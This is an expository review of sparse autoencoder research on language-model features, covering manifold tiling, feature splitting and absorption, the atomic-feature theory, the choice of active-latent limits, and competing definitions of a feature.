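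### Counting the characters in a line

To predict a line break in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to estimate how many characters the current line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions accounting for 95% of their variance. Replacing one count's average with another's in those six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break.

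The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would use 150 dimensions, and placing all the counts along a single straight line, which would not separate them well enough. On the curve, nearby counts have similar directions and distant ones are easy to tell apart. A linear probe with a single output still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that a network represents a quantity along a line.

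Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million cover the curve. For example, one fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the character count rises. Two or three latents are active at a time, and together the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

Ten latents is a small number for such a large dictionary, and dictionaries of other sizes had latents with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call this tiling "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiling, but a circle has no endpoint to act as an anchor. Some latents did split, but by line width. Of three that covered roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters, one fired on lines of any width, another preferred long lines, and the third preferred positions close to the line's limit.

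### Why sparse training favours fragments

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove two results about a feature that can point in any direction within d dimensions. The first counts the latents needed. If the feature has strength t and at most k latents fire at once, then bringing every point within a distance ε of its reconstruction takes a number of latents that grows at least as fast as

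(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a circle with one active latent, the bound is t/ε. This agrees with the table, because halving the distance divides the squared error by four. In four dimensions, halving the distance multiplies the bound by eight. If d latents can fire together, d latents are enough to reduce the error to zero.

The second result is that the true axes are not an optimal dictionary when there is a spare latent. Suppose the dictionary has one latent along each true axis and one spare. An L1 penalty of weight λ shrinks each active latent's activation by λ. For a point halfway between two axes, this leaves an error of length λ√2, while a single latent aligned with the point would leave an error of only λ. If the point has strength 1 and λ = 0.1, the aligned latent reduces the loss, defined as half the squared error plus the penalty, from about 0.131 to 0.095. As the spare latent turns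 towards the point, the total loss stays level until the latent begins to fire, and is lower from then on.

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that adding latents lowers the loss until every direction lies within an angle of about λ/t of some latent. Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries has no such stopping point. One aligned latent always needs less activation than two, so an optimal dictionary with enough latents gives each *ray* of data (a half-line starting from the decoder bias) its own latent. Inputs on the same ray differ only in strength, so they can share a latent. Inputs within λ of the bias need none.

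Splitting stops if the data lie on a few rays. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents fired, one for each arm. On a circle centred on the bias, every point has its own ray. By Dorrell's criterion, a new latent lowers the loss if some input's error is longer than λ. With n evenly spaced latents, the longest error is λ/cos(π/n), which is always above λ, so another latent always lowers the loss. But the longest error exceeds λ by only about 0.5% at n = 32, so the gains soon become negligible.

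Endless splitting can also occur without a curve, because an activation that sums many features in varying proportions usually lies on a ray that no other activation shares. In the limit, the dictionary can have one latent per input, as a commenter on Till's post suggested.

### Common curves and rare features

Real dictionaries are limited in size, so latents that tile a curve are unavailable for other features. Michaud and colleagues model training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. A large α means features quickly become rare, and a small β means the loss keeps falling slowly as more latents tile the same curve.

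If every feature is discrete and needs only one latent, a dictionary of N latents finds the N most common features. If all of them are curves, the result depends on which exponent is larger:

- **If β is larger than α,** the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- **If β is smaller than α,** it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because tiling common curves reduces the loss more than finding rare features does.

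With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary 1,000 times as large finds only about 126 times as many features. A single curve can cause the problem. In a simulation where the most common feature was a curve and all the others were discrete, 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic shapes to measure how the loss falls as the number of latents grows. On a circle, the loss kept falling up to dozens of latents, and on spheres in more dimensions up to at least 10,000. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. But when the strength of the feature also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. These latents probably correspond to the positive and negative ends of a set of axes, a solution that Dalili and Mahdavi prove is not optimal.

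Varying the strength adds no new rays, so an ideal dictionary would still tile the shape. Trained SAEs don't, likely because an ordinary latent fires whenever its encoder reading passes a fixed threshold. If the threshold lets a latent fire within 22.5° of its direction at strength 0.5, it fires within about 77° at strength 2, so it no longer picks out a narrow tile. The circles that Engels and colleagues found do vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this variation probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause the problem in practice.

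The paper's evidence from real SAEs is inconclusive. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, how often latents fire fell as a power of their rank, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. The paper takes this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but its formula has 1 + α in the exponent, so these values would make α negative. A negative α would favour the harmless case if latents fired as often as the features they stand for, but absorption and tiling itself could both distort the frequencies.

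Fine tiling should also produce latents with nearly identical decoder columns. The Gemma Scope SAEs had few of these. In one of them, whenever a latent's nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, that neighbour never fired in over 250 million tokens. An SAE trained on the vision model Inception v1 had more near-identical columns, but some may be duplicates. This check also misses coarse tilings, such as seven latents for the days of the week, because evenly spaced latents on a circle have neighbours above 0.97 only when there are at least 26 latents.

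### Tiling in language-model dictionaries

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, one small group of latents fires across the whole manifold and reconstructs it, using no more latents than the manifold has dimensions. A circle counts as two-dimensional here because it lies in a plane. In *shattering*, different latents fire on different parts of the manifold, with little overlap. In *dilution*, many latents fire on overlapping parts, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the whole.

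They tested this on 48 synthetic manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. TopK SAEs came closest to capture when about four latents could fire on each input, and did worse with fewer or more. They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, adding latents to a group kept improving its reconstruction of the manifold well after the group had more latents than the manifold has dimensions, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime.

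Many SAEs had latents that fired on years with a particular final digit, and other latents for the decade. This looks more like two features that combine than small steps along a single timeline, so an ordered concept is not necessarily one smooth curve.

Firing patterns can help identify which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents fire together, allowing for how often each one fires and for indirect links through other latents. Positive links within a group suggest capture, negative links suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution. In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the groups clearly, but similarity between decoder columns did not. Engels and colleagues relied on that similarity to find their circles, which may be one reason they found so few.

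Dalili and Mahdavi instead change the SAE so that each unit is a block of several directions. Their subspace-aware version, SASA, is trained with a limit on how many blocks are active and no L1 penalty on the coordinates within a block. A separate penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need. They prove that the best solution for a single multi-dimensional feature puts the whole feature in one block if the block is large enough and the penalty is not too strong.

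On layer 7 of GPT-2, SASA had an average absorption rate of 0.046, compared with 0.114 for a TopK SAE trained on the same data. It explained slightly less of the variance, 98.9% against 99.3%. A two-dimensional block could also contain two separate one-dimensional features, so each block's contents would still need a test like the one Engels and colleagues used. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that every SAE design, which would include SASA, relies on assumptions about how networks encode concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts it can detect.

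### One curve or several directions

All these shapes are compatible with the view that every feature is one-dimensional. The circle could consist of two one-dimensional features, cos θ and sin θ, whose values are related. The weekday circle could also be seven features with overlapping directions, only one of which is active at a time. On this view, which fits Peng and colleagues' idea of a fixed list of features, the manifold is only the pattern that a few one-dimensional features make when their activations are correlated.

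Reconstructing the activations can't show whether a feature is one multi-dimensional feature or several lower-dimensional ones, because both descriptions can produce the same activations. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that any multi-dimensional feature is also a sum of lower-dimensional ones. Gurnee and colleagues treat their ten latents and their curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and value the curve because it is simpler. They call the extra pieces in the latent description a "complexity tax".

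Examining the gaps between the latents is a better way to tell whether the network represents a continuous quantity or only a few separate features. If the quantity is continuous, some inputs should produce activations in the gaps, and moving an activation there should make the network behave as it does for an intermediate value. If there are only a few separate features, the gaps should be empty or have no consistent meaning.

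On the weekday circle, ordinary text rarely produces activations between the days. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift Mistral 7B's activations towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle could represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, similar to the effect of irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart.

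In sentences that stop just before naming an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but mostly outside the circle.

The gaps between days on the circle also don't seem to represent uncertainty about the day. When the input was a sentence about a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed near one day's direction. Gupta and colleagues also moved activations steadily around the circle in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, although part of this pattern arises because the output has a separate word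 for each day.

Seven overlapping features are therefore a reasonable description of weekdays, and a dictionary would gain little by dividing the circle further. But weekdays are discrete, so they are a poor test of continuous features in general. Character counts are a better test because every count along the curve occurs in ordinary text and each latent covers a range of about 20 or more counts, so the model needs the values in between.

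The way the model uses the count is another reason to describe it as a curve. To detect that a line is nearly full, some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with a similar curve for the line's width. The same step can be described accurately as a long list of interactions between pairs of latents, so the curve is preferable here mainly because it is simpler.

Bhalla and colleagues found that the output changes smoothly as they move an activation from one colour or temperature to another. They also report smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday, where Gupta and colleagues found no sign that the points in between mean anything, so smoothness alone doesn't show that intermediate points are meaningful. A stronger test would be to move an activation halfway between red and orange, ask the model several different questions about the colour, and check whether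 its answers match those it gives for a reddish orange.

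## The case for atomic features

As a dictionary grows, its latents can split, absorb one another, merge into combinations or divide up a curve. Peng and colleagues argue that a definite list of features, which they call atoms, could still underlie this variation. If atoms exist, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, and Peng and colleagues looked for such latents in two models.

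### One efficient dictionary

The theory starts from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. A network turns an input x into a vector

f(x) = Az(x)

where the M columns of A are the directions of the atoms, each of length 1, and z(x) lists the atoms' strengths. Strengths can't be negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. Two different lists of up to K atoms must also never produce the same vector. Formally, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries.

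Other dictionaries might produce the same vectors, so Theorem 1 asks when A is the only sensible choice. It assumes that the inputs are rich, meaning that every set of K atoms occurs together, in strengths that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices could contain. It then follows that:

- No exact dictionary, however large, can describe every input with fewer than K active latents.
- An exact dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs.
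- An exact dictionary with M latents, at most K of them active at once, consists of the atoms themselves.

Latents such as "red triangle" cannot completely replace separate latents for "red" and "triangle" if the strengths of the two features vary freely. Red triangles then fill part of a plane, but each combined latent covers only one line through it, and no finite number of lines can fill that area.

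The proof of the second result is a counting argument. Suppose a rival dictionary uses fewer than 2K active latents on every input. Any K atoms occur together on some inputs, so between them they use fewer than 2K of the rival's latents. Any 2K atoms are linearly independent, so representing them takes at least 2K latents. Peng and colleagues prove that, under these two constraints, every atom can be paired with a different rival latent, so the rival has at least M latents. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide computer-checked proofs in Lean.

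Richness is a demanding assumption. With 131,072 atoms and 128 active at once, there are about 10^439 possible sets, and each has to occur. Parent and child features break the assumption outright, because "poodle" never occurs without "dog". If a parent with direction p has strength s and its child with direction c has strength t, then

sp + tc = (s + λt)p + t(c − λp)

for any λ. We can therefore subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and make up for it by raising the parent's strength. For λ of zero or more, the two descriptions have the same atoms active on the same inputs. In families like this, the theory claims to recover when each atom is active, but not its exact direction.

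When K is 2 or more, the condition on γ also excludes, for example, a dictionary with separate latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle", because the "red triangle" direction is a scaled sum of the other two. Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce this condition, so the theory may not apply to a trained SAE.

### The most common atoms first

A real SAE probably has fewer latents than the network has atoms, and it always makes some errors. Theorem 2, which the paper calls the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. If a dictionary has m latents, at most K active at once, and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom for which

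pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here C depends on neither m nor M. An atom is recovered if a latent points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the most common atoms are recovered first and rarer ones later.

A dictionary made of the m most common atoms makes errors only when a rarer atom is present, so its average error is at most proportional to T(m). A near-optimal dictionary can't do much worse, so it must accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain a much more common atom, such as "cat". Each accurately reconstructed combination of K atoms spans the same space as some set of K latents. The only direction shared by all the combinations that include "cat" is the "cat" direction, so the only latent shared by all the corresponding sets must point in that direction. This argument requires that any two atoms sometimes occur without each other and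 that their strengths vary freely.

The theorem guarantees very little in practice. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as m^(1−1/α). For α = 2 this is the square root of m, which is 64 for 4,096 latents and 362 for 131,072, before allowing for the constant. The constants in the proof put C above 10^3000 for K = 32, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an SAE of realistic size that has fewer latents than there are atoms.

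Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and point to simulations in which SAEs recovered far more. In one setting, the data had 4,096 known atoms, eight of them active per input, and the SAEs could use eight latents at a time. About 94–96% of the latents in each SAE had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger SAE.

### One, two and three latents for pets

Theorem 3 extends the recovery principle to families of one parent and two children, in which the parent is always active together with exactly one child. It implies that a dictionary with about three latents per family should have one for the parent and one for each child. A surprising consequence is that if a parent latent disappears as the dictionary grows, it should return when the dictionary grows further.

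The paper's example has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". Every pet is either a cat or a dog, and an atom that is present has strength 1. With directions at right angles, the best dictionaries are:

| Latents | Directions | Active per pet | Squared error | Does one latent fire on all pets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2, (pet + dog)/√2 | 1 | 0 | No |
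| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 | 0 | Yes |

Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions "molecules". A small dictionary has a molecule for the whole family, a medium one has a molecule for each kind of pet, and a large one has the separate atoms.

The example doesn't explain why the parent latent would return in the last step. Two latents already reconstruct every cat and dog exactly, with only one active at a time. A third can't reduce the error, and switching to the three atoms would double the number of active latents. This holds as long as the strengths are fixed and "pet" never occurs alone.

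In the theorem, the parent latent returns because the strengths of the features vary. One cat might have 0.9 of "pet" and 0.2 of "cat", and another the reverse. Cats then fill a quarter of a plane, which takes two latents to describe, and dogs fill a quarter of another plane. The planes meet only along the "pet" direction, so three latents are enough only if cats and dogs share a latent in that direction.

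How strongly this favours the parent depends on how much the strengths vary. The following calculation is not from the paper. If the two strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the molecule for cats leaves an average squared error of 1/12, which separate atoms remove. A latent for an unrelated atom with the same spread of strengths would remove 1/3 each time that atom occurs. An extra latent is therefore better used for the parent if pets are more than four times as common as the unrelated atom. If the strengths stay near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, pets have to be about 100 times as common. Both figures ignore the penalty for having another latent active.

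An SAE is also more likely to learn a "pet" latent when the parent feature sometimes occurs alone, as with a pet that is neither a cat nor a dog. But that latent may fire only on those other pets, an effect called absorption.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). These models turn a whole text into a single vector so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings. The team embedded about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and encyclopedia passages. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, doubling the size each time and raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew.

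A latent counted as persistent if every larger SAE had a match for it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron persisted through all five larger SAEs. In the larger SAEs, latents that fired more often were much more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

However, a threshold of 0.7 can miss splitting. In the pet example, the single latent's direction has a similarity of 0.87 with each of the two molecules and 0.82 with "pet". The latent would count as persistent throughout, even though the medium dictionary has no latent that fires on all pets. Comparing activations is a stricter test, at least when a latent splits into three or more equally common parts. By that measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted.

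The second test compared SAEs trained on different texts, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets built from other sources. These SAEs had 16,384 latents, and between 26% and 59% of their directions matched across training sets. At most 15% of principal components matched, with a median of 1%.

PCA is an easy baseline to beat. In Saxe and colleagues' four-item dataset, one extra property was enough to change which items the weaker modes grouped together. A clustering method such as k-means might be harder to beat, because different collections of text share many common topics. The paper uses k-means only to compare sizes. As the number of clusters grew, all the clusters became smaller, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added narrower ones.

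For the third test, the researchers used categories with known members: words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. For each category, they picked the single latent that performed best on half of the data and measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, so larger dictionaries were better at detecting both broad and narrow categories. The largest Gemini SAE also contained 114,762 pairs in which a narrow latent usually fired only alongside a broader one, such as "potatoes" with "food" and "hash browns" with "potatoes".

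### The return of the letter "a"

Some broad latents did disappear and come back. The clearest example is the Gemini latent that best detects words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words it detects in four groups:

| Latents in the SAE | Active at once | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
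| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents detect 78–89% of the words in the last three groups, and these latents' directions mix the longer prefix with "a". The main latent still points almost entirely along the "a" direction. Comparing directions would therefore identify the main latent at all three SAE sizes, although it misses most "ab" words at one of them.

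The number of active latents also changes in this table. When Peng and colleagues trained smaller SAEs with 128 active latents, the U-shape disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the higher limit may explain the parent's return in the main experiment better than the extra latents do, and there is little direct evidence that a larger dictionary brings the parent back. A higher limit may not solve the problem in other models, since "A is for Absorption" found absorption at every size and sparsity it tested.

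Raising the limit kept parent latents intact but made directions less stable. The share of persistent directions fell from 72.6% to 58.7% in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, and from 69.4% to 63.6% in the Nemotron SAE.

### The wrong number of active latents

The recovery principle applies only if the SAE has a suitable limit on active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) varied this limit (L0). Their main toy dataset has 50 orthogonal features with correlated activity, and an average of 11 are active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 found all 50. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed several features, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

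When too few latents are active, an SAE reduces its error by adding to each latent part of the features that usually occur with its own, and subtracting part of the features that rarely do. A latent for French poetry might then contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Poor training doesn't explain this, because in a smaller test with five features, the researchers started the SAE at the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8 instead of 2, and training still moved it away.

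These mixtures lower reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, and such a plot would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the same data. An average of 7.6 of the 25 most common features are active at once, and the latents were cleanest when L0 was near that value, although they still contained parts of features that had no latent of their own. In the recovery principle, dictionaries of every size have the same K, which may explain why 128 active latents made directions in the smaller SAEs less persistent.

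For language models, nobody knows the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small groups of latents were best at classifying text when L0 was around 200, but many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The correct L0 may also differ from latent to latent. On one Gemma layer, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

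This makes the atomic theory harder to refute, because if a large SAE has no latent for some parent feature, a defender can answer that its L0 was wrong. Testing the theory therefore requires a way to choose L0 that doesn't depend on finding the expected features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which decoder columns are least similar on average, which matched the true L0 in their toy data. But on one Gemma layer, the similarity was almost constant over a wide range of L0 values, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The measure could also be misleading if a network represents related features in similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues' word networks did.

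Peng and colleagues explain clusters of latents in the same way. In their view, Claude 3 Sonnet's latents for places in San Francisco lie close together because they are molecules that share an atom, and they would move apart if more latents could be active. In the Gemini SAEs, the median similarity between latents for prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. The number of active latents also doubled, so either change could have caused the drop.

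### Different random seeds

The results in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) seem hard to reconcile with a fixed list of atoms. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia 160M, where each had 32,768 latents, and only 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,072.

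The overlap fell when the researchers added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not give a complete or universal list of a model's features.

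The recovery principle predicts agreement only on the more common atoms, so it allows many latents to differ. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with new seeds:

| Latents | Matched in the retrained SAE | Persistent in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

The share of latents that are matched falls as the dictionary grows, but their number rises 38-fold. The declining percentages that Paulo and Belrose report are therefore compatible with a growing set of reproducible latents. At 32,768 latents, the persistent share is only slightly below the share that survives a change of seed alone, so much of the apparent effect of dictionary size at that point may be variation between training runs.

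In the Pythia SAEs, the latents that fired most often were generally shared, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. This fits the recovery principle less well, though these unshared latents could be molecules, which needn't be the same in every run.

### The largest dictionary as the reference

Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest Gemini SAE as the atoms for describing small dictionaries. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent SAE fires on the word "transform", the Transformers film franchise and electrical transformers. They approximate its direction with a sum of 17 latents from the largest SAE, and the main ones have narrower meanings, such as the franchise alone.

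This doesn't show that the narrower latents are more basic. Leask and colleagues did the reverse and partly rebuilt a large SAE's latents from a much smaller set of directions. If we can write each dictionary in terms of the other, we need another reason to call one of them atomic. The largest SAE is also an uncertain reference because the researchers did not retrain it with a second seed. If the trend in the table continues, fewer than half of its latents would reappear if they did.

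Latents that match across models might be better candidates for atomic features. The largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs have about 11,000 pairs of latents, about 8% of each dictionary, whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.7. One pair is for species of milkvetch, a group of flowering plants. The matching latents can't be accidents of one network or one training run, although a bias in the SAE method could affect both models alike.

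Latents could also persist without being atoms. The theory predicts that common atoms will reappear in larger dictionaries, but a mixture that always lowers the training loss would reappear too. A useful control would be to train SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the embeddings but no underlying atoms. If about 70% of those latents also persisted, the result for the real models would be weak evidence for atoms.

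### Evidence from a residual stream

Peng and colleagues leave SAEs trained on activations for individual tokens to later work, although most studies of language models use them. These activations often come from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. An embedding model's output instead summarizes a whole text, and may be easier to divide into topics.

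In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia, but the matching criterion was easier to meet because it used only decoder directions and allowed several latents to have the same match. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

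The stable latents fired more than twice as often as the unstable ones, and removing them worsened the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable latents. The unstable latents responded mostly to punctuation and fragments of words. The researchers also pooled latents from several runs and built new SAEs from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. These results fit the idea that most runs recover a common core of atoms.

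Although the directions of individual unstable latents changed from run to run, together they covered much the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data whose true features lay in such a region. The SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features. Unstable latents are therefore compatible both with atoms that training fails to separate and with a region that has no preferred directions, like the evenly filled disc that colour and shape latents described equally well along either set of axes.

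## What could count as a single feature

The experiments described so far varied different things, and only some had a known list of features to compare the results with:

| Experiment | What varied | True features known? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, correlated pairs | Hidden width and how often features were active | Yes | Right angles with enough room, then side by side, then merged |
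| Saxe and colleagues, deep linear network | Training time or hidden width | Yes | Broad categories divided into finer ones, and related items stayed close |
| Prieto and colleagues, word networks | Hidden width | Yes | Related words clustered, and the clusters loosened with width |
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer language model | Dictionary size | No | Latents split into clusters of narrower ones |
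| *A is for Absorption*, toy data | Whether one feature implied another | Yes | The parent latent stopped firing alongside its child |
| *A is for Absorption*, Gemma 2 2B | Dictionary size and L0 | First letters only | Larger and sparser dictionaries had more gaps |
| Anders and colleagues, colours and shapes | SAE training settings | Yes | Most latents merged a colour with a shape |
| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 | Dictionary size | No | Some latents split, some merged and some were new |
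| Michaud and colleagues, synthetic shapes | Dictionary size | Yes | More latents tiled the same curve |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Dictionary size and L0 | No | Most latents persisted, and a few broad ones vanished and returned |

Only the first three rows describe changes in a network. The rest describe dictionaries.

The rows marked "yes" are also weaker evidence about what a feature is than they seem. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues call each input number a feature because they imagine it as a neuron in a hypothetical larger network. Experimenters choose the list of features, so a toy experiment can show whether a network or a dictionary reproduces that list, but not whether a language model has such a list. To find that out, we need a criterion for what counts as one feature.

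### Three working definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and found a problem with each. The broadest is that a feature is any function of the input. This includes properties that nobody has a word for, but it also makes "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" as good features as "cat". We also can't use it to decide whether "red triangle" is one feature or two, because "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" all qualify.

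A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. This fits the cases that led researchers to talk about features, such as neurons that detect curves, and it excludes "cat minus car". But AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that chemists don't yet recognise. Under this definition, that structure would become a feature only once chemists recognised it, which would be odd.

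A network's property can also be close to a human one without matching it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of inputs. The concept "starts with b" is the set of tokens starting with b, and a latent is treated as the set of inputs on which it fires. The overlap between the two sets measures how well the latent matches the concept. For each letter in each of 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, they took the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter, and most were broader. One latent for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it detected a b near the start of the token.

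On this account, a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Nick Cammarata that the vision neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects a single shape common to both. If so, what we would describe in English as a mixture of cat and car may be one feature in that network. The set-based account makes such mismatches measurable, but it doesn't determine which sets are features, because any set of inputs counts as a concept. It also leaves out how strongly a latent fires and how it affects the output.

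Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a different definition in mind, in which a feature is a property that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network. They call this definition slightly circular. It allows for features that people don't understand and probably excludes "cat minus car". It also lets a property count as a feature in a small network where no neuron represents it cleanly.

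Whether this definition gives a stable set of features depends on what happens to existing neurons as networks grow. If larger networks keep a "dog" neuron and add one for "poodle", the set grows without losing any features. But if neurons for poodles and terriers replace the "dog" neuron, "dog" counts as a feature in the smaller network but not in the larger one.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes limited to one or a few neurons. Some properties got a dedicated neuron only in larger models, and many stayed much the same or appeared somewhat randomly. Others seemed to split. As an illustration, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model might replace one neuron for text in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python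 code and shouting.

It is hard to be sure that a neuron has split, because there is more than one reason a probe might need several neurons. A property such as "athlete" might be in superposition, or it might be the union of neurons for different kinds of athlete. Gurnee and colleagues point out that in a union only one of the neurons fires for each athlete. That test doesn't help with a combination such as "living female soccer player", where three neurons should fire together.

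Elhage and colleagues explain this definition using curves, which are an awkward example. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, vision models have about ten curve neurons, each responding to a range of orientations. A larger network could use twenty narrower ones, and no size is obviously "sufficient". The definition therefore gives a stable answer only for properties that large networks retain without subdividing further.

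### The finest latents

Another option is to treat each of the narrowest latents found so far as a single feature. We can often rebuild a coarse latent by adding up finer ones, but we can't recover the fine distinctions from the coarse latent. The best case for this view is the base64 latents, which unexpectedly distinguish between kinds of encoded text.

In the set-based account, splitting replaces one set of inputs with several that barely overlap and together cover about the same inputs. Splitting has no clear stopping point before each set contains a single input. For example, 32 latents divide a circle more finely than 16 do, but that doesn't make them more correct.

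Latents can also overlap without forming a strict hierarchy from coarse to fine. In one SAE that Zhang and colleagues examined, the main latent for s missed 682 tokens starting with that letter. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", so it is narrower than the s latent without being a part of it. Almost all the latents that fired on such missed tokens were like this, so some of what looks like a child absorbing its parent may be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts.

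### The shortest description

By one criterion, the features are whichever latents let us send a network's activations in the shortest message. The message contains a dictionary, sent once, and a list of the active latents and their strengths for each input. A small dictionary requires long lists, but each latent in a huge one takes many bits to identify, so the best size should lie somewhere in between.

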